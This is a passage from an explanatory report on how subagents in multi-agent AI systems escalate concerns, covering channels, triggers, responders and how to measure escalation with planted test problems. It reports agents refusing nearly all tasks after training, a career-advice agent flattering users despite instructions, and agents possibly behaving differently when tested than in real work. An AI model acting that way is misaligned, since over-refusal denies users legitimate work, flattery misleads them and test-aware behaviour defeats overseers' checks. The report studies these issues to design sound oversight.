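Training can also go too far. In one set-up in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a reward of just 0.05 for refusing led an agent to refuse 99.9 percent of the time. Even without such training, about three quarters of Claude Opus 4.6's questions on the programming tasks did not address the gaps. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that occur when users delegate work to agents, with separate categories for escalating too little and escalating too much.

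Copies of an agent share its blind spots. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that agents built on similar models can fail on the same inputs. If ten people each had an independent 39 percent chance of reporting a hazard, at least one would report it 99 percent of the time. If ten copies of a model each had the same 39 percent chance but always behaved alike, the hazard would be reported 39 percent of the time.

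A developer could also take the decision to escalate away from the agent. *LEASH* (2026) hands a task from a weaker agent to a stronger one when a measure of uncertainty crosses a threshold. The designers set the threshold to produce roughly the escalation rate they want. This doesn't depend on the agent's willingness to object, but it may miss problems where the weaker agent is confident and wrong, so agents still need a way to raise concerns that don't trigger the threshold.

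### What has to come with the right

A written right to escalate should come with a working channel, stated conditions for using it, someone who responds, a way for the subagent to continue other work while it waits, and a named agent responsible for the whole job.

An escalation route can fail for mundane reasons. In *ImpossibleBench*, an instruction to stop had much less effect than a working option to end the run. Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, examined 944 problem reports from open-source projects and found that faults in orchestration and execution were the most common. In one report, a manager agent passed structured data to software that expected plain text. An escalation could get lost in the same way. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) includes a category for attempted escalations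 that don't restore human control.

Developers should send test escalations along the whole route and check that a person receives them. At least one route should bypass the orchestrator, because the concern may be about the orchestrator's own instructions. NHS guardians exist partly to give staff a similar way around their managers. An escalation that contains only "I have a concern" leaves the recipient with a lot of work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends sending the original task, the progress so far, the reason for escalating with evidence, a suggested next step and enough saved information to resume from the same point.

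A specific trigger, such as "escalate if two requirements conflict", is easier to follow and check than a general invitation to "raise any serious concern". Workers have the same advantage when a refinery sets its shutdown criteria in advance. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) compared 17,930 turns of conversation with the instructions given to a career-advice agent. The agent kept to its limit on reply length, but it praised people in half of its turns despite being told not to flatter them, and almost never challenged them despite being told to do so gently. It ran on GPT-4o, an old model, and newer ones may follow vague instructions better.

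Even clear rules don't guarantee compliance, as the handbook tests showed. Where software can detect a trigger, such as an attempt to delete customer records, it should pause the action automatically. Reid and colleagues similarly advise organisations to control what agents can do, for instance with approval gates, rather than try to perfect their reasoning. The general right to escalate should still cover anything not on the list of triggers.

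Someone also has to answer each escalation. At Toyota a team leader came within seconds, while many NHS staff doubt that their organisation would act on a concern. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) sends each escalation to an appropriate person or group rather than a general inbox. The recipient must have the power to change the work, unlike the project manager in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment, which could only read the team's files. An orchestrator that automatically replies "continue as instructed" would be even less useful.

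If an agent loses a whole night's work whenever it asks a question, its owner will be tempted to discourage questions. For the Australian water crews, too, stopping was easy mainly when another crew could finish the job. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes suspending an agent until a higher authority responds. *CHAP* also lets an agent ask a question with a default answer that applies if nobody replies in time. A default suits choices that are easy to reverse. For a dangerous step, silence should never count as approval, so the best arrangement is probably to block that step and let the agent continue with unrelated work. This recommendation rests mainly on evidence about people.

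The case for a named agent comes from tests on AI agents. On the sepsis task, the effect of appointing a safety lead ranged from nothing for teams of Claude Opus 4.1 to a 79-point rise in the share of cases caught for teams of Claude Mythos Preview. Srinivasan and colleagues also had teams write consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Teams of Opus 4.1 with an ethics lead outside the usual chain of delegation scored better on ethics than a single agent did. A safety lead combined with a written safety specification was the most reliable arrangement overall, but the researchers tested only Claude models.

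Naming an agent doesn't make it answerable the way an employee is. Reid and colleagues stress that agents aren't accountable for their actions, so a person still has to be responsible for the system.

### Measuring use with planted problems

A developer can measure how often subagents escalate by giving them tasks with planted problems and mixing in sound tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that subagents escalate 78 of 200 tasks with a planted problem (39 percent) and 30 of 1,000 sound ones (3 percent). The usual margin of error for the first figure is:

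1.96 × √(0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.07

The true rate is therefore probably between 32 and 46 percent if the 200 tasks are independent. If they are 20 problems repeated ten times each, and an agent nearly always does the same thing each time, the test provides little more information than 20 tasks would, and the range could be as wide as 18 to 60 percent.

The 39 percent isn't a use rate, because the agents may not have noticed every problem. Suppose their visible reasoning shows that they identified 120 of the 200, including all 78 that they escalated. The use rate is then 78 ÷ 120, or 65 percent. They identified another 42 problems without escalating them and missed 80, so fixing most of the failures would require better detection.

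The planted problems should also appear at realistic points in the work. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude only the description of a database task and no tools to explore the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61 to 11 percent. Agents discover many problems only after they start, so a test that lets them object only at the beginning would miss most of the objections that matter.

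### What the people who answer would see

Suppose 1 percent of real tasks have a problem. Out of 10,000 tasks, 100 have one, and the subagents escalate 39 of them. They also escalate 3 percent of the 9,900 sound tasks, which is 297. The people who answer receive 336 escalations, of which only 39, or about 12 percent, are warranted.

The other rows show what happens when one of the numbers changes:

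| Problems escalated | Sound tasks escalated | Tasks with a problem | Escalations per 10,000 tasks | Share warranted | Problems not escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 3% | 1% | 336 | 12% | 61 |
| 80% | 3% | 1% | 377 | 21% | 20 |
| 39% | 0.5% | 1% | 89 | 44% | 61 |
| 39% | 3% | 10% | 660 | 59% | 610 |
| 39% | 3% | 0.1% | 304 | 1% | 6 |

Doubling the share of problems that agents escalate prevents far more harm and barely changes the workload of answering escalations. Cutting false alarms greatly reduces that workload but doesn't catch any more problems. A developer needs to know both the share of problems that agents escalate and the rate of false alarms. The share of escalations that are warranted is a poor guide on its own to how well the agents behave, because it depends heavily on how common problems are.

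It may be acceptable that only 12% of escalations flag a real problem. Under the rule that DiSorbo and Ju propose, answering them is worthwhile if missing a real problem is more than 8.6 times as bad as having to answer one escalation (336 ÷ 39). At ten minutes per answer, the 336 escalations would take 56 hours, or 86 minutes for each real problem, which is reasonable for a deleted patient database but too long for a badly formatted spreadsheet.

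The calculation assumes that people review every escalation carefully. Someone who finds nothing wrong in seven out of eight escalations may start dismissing them at a glance. If people dismissed half of the warranted escalations, the system would catch about 20 percent of the problems instead of 39 percent.

Penalising agents for every false alarm would be risky, because it could make them as wary of escalating as operators were of shutting down the plant with the runaway reaction. A milder penalty can discourage careless questions without making silence the safest choice. Under the per-question rewards that Trinh and colleagues used, a question that hits a gap adds 0.3 and one that misses subtracts 0.1, so asking increases the reward on average if the chance of hitting a gap is above 25 percent. *CHAP* treats a high rate of abstention as a possible sign of missing tools or unclear policies,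 so some false alarms may also reveal problems worth fixing.

A task that no agent escalated is only slightly less likely to have a problem than a task picked at random. In the first row, 61 of the 9,664 such tasks (0.6 percent) still have a problem, compared with 1 percent of all tasks.

### Whether agents behave the same outside the test

Agents may behave differently in tests than in real work, as people may when someone is watching. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent's choices in a simplified test may not carry over to real situations with time pressure and complicated trade-offs. An agent that recognises a planted problem as a test might escalate it and then ignore a similar problem in real work.

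They recommend testing in stages that gradually increase exposure to real consequences, and comparing simulations with data from actual use. A developer could start in a simulation, then plant harmless problems among real tasks. Some tests should include an orchestrator that is impatient or claims special expertise, since Huang and colleagues found that a few words about experience could reverse a team's decision. The developer should also repeat the tests after any change to the model or its instructions, because new instructions can stop an agent from escalating, as happened with Claude Fable 5.1.

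People should also check a random sample of real tasks on which the agents said nothing. With the invented numbers above, a sample of 1,000 such tasks would contain about six problems, so finding them is slow. But it can reveal problems that neither the agents nor the people who planted the test problems had thought of.
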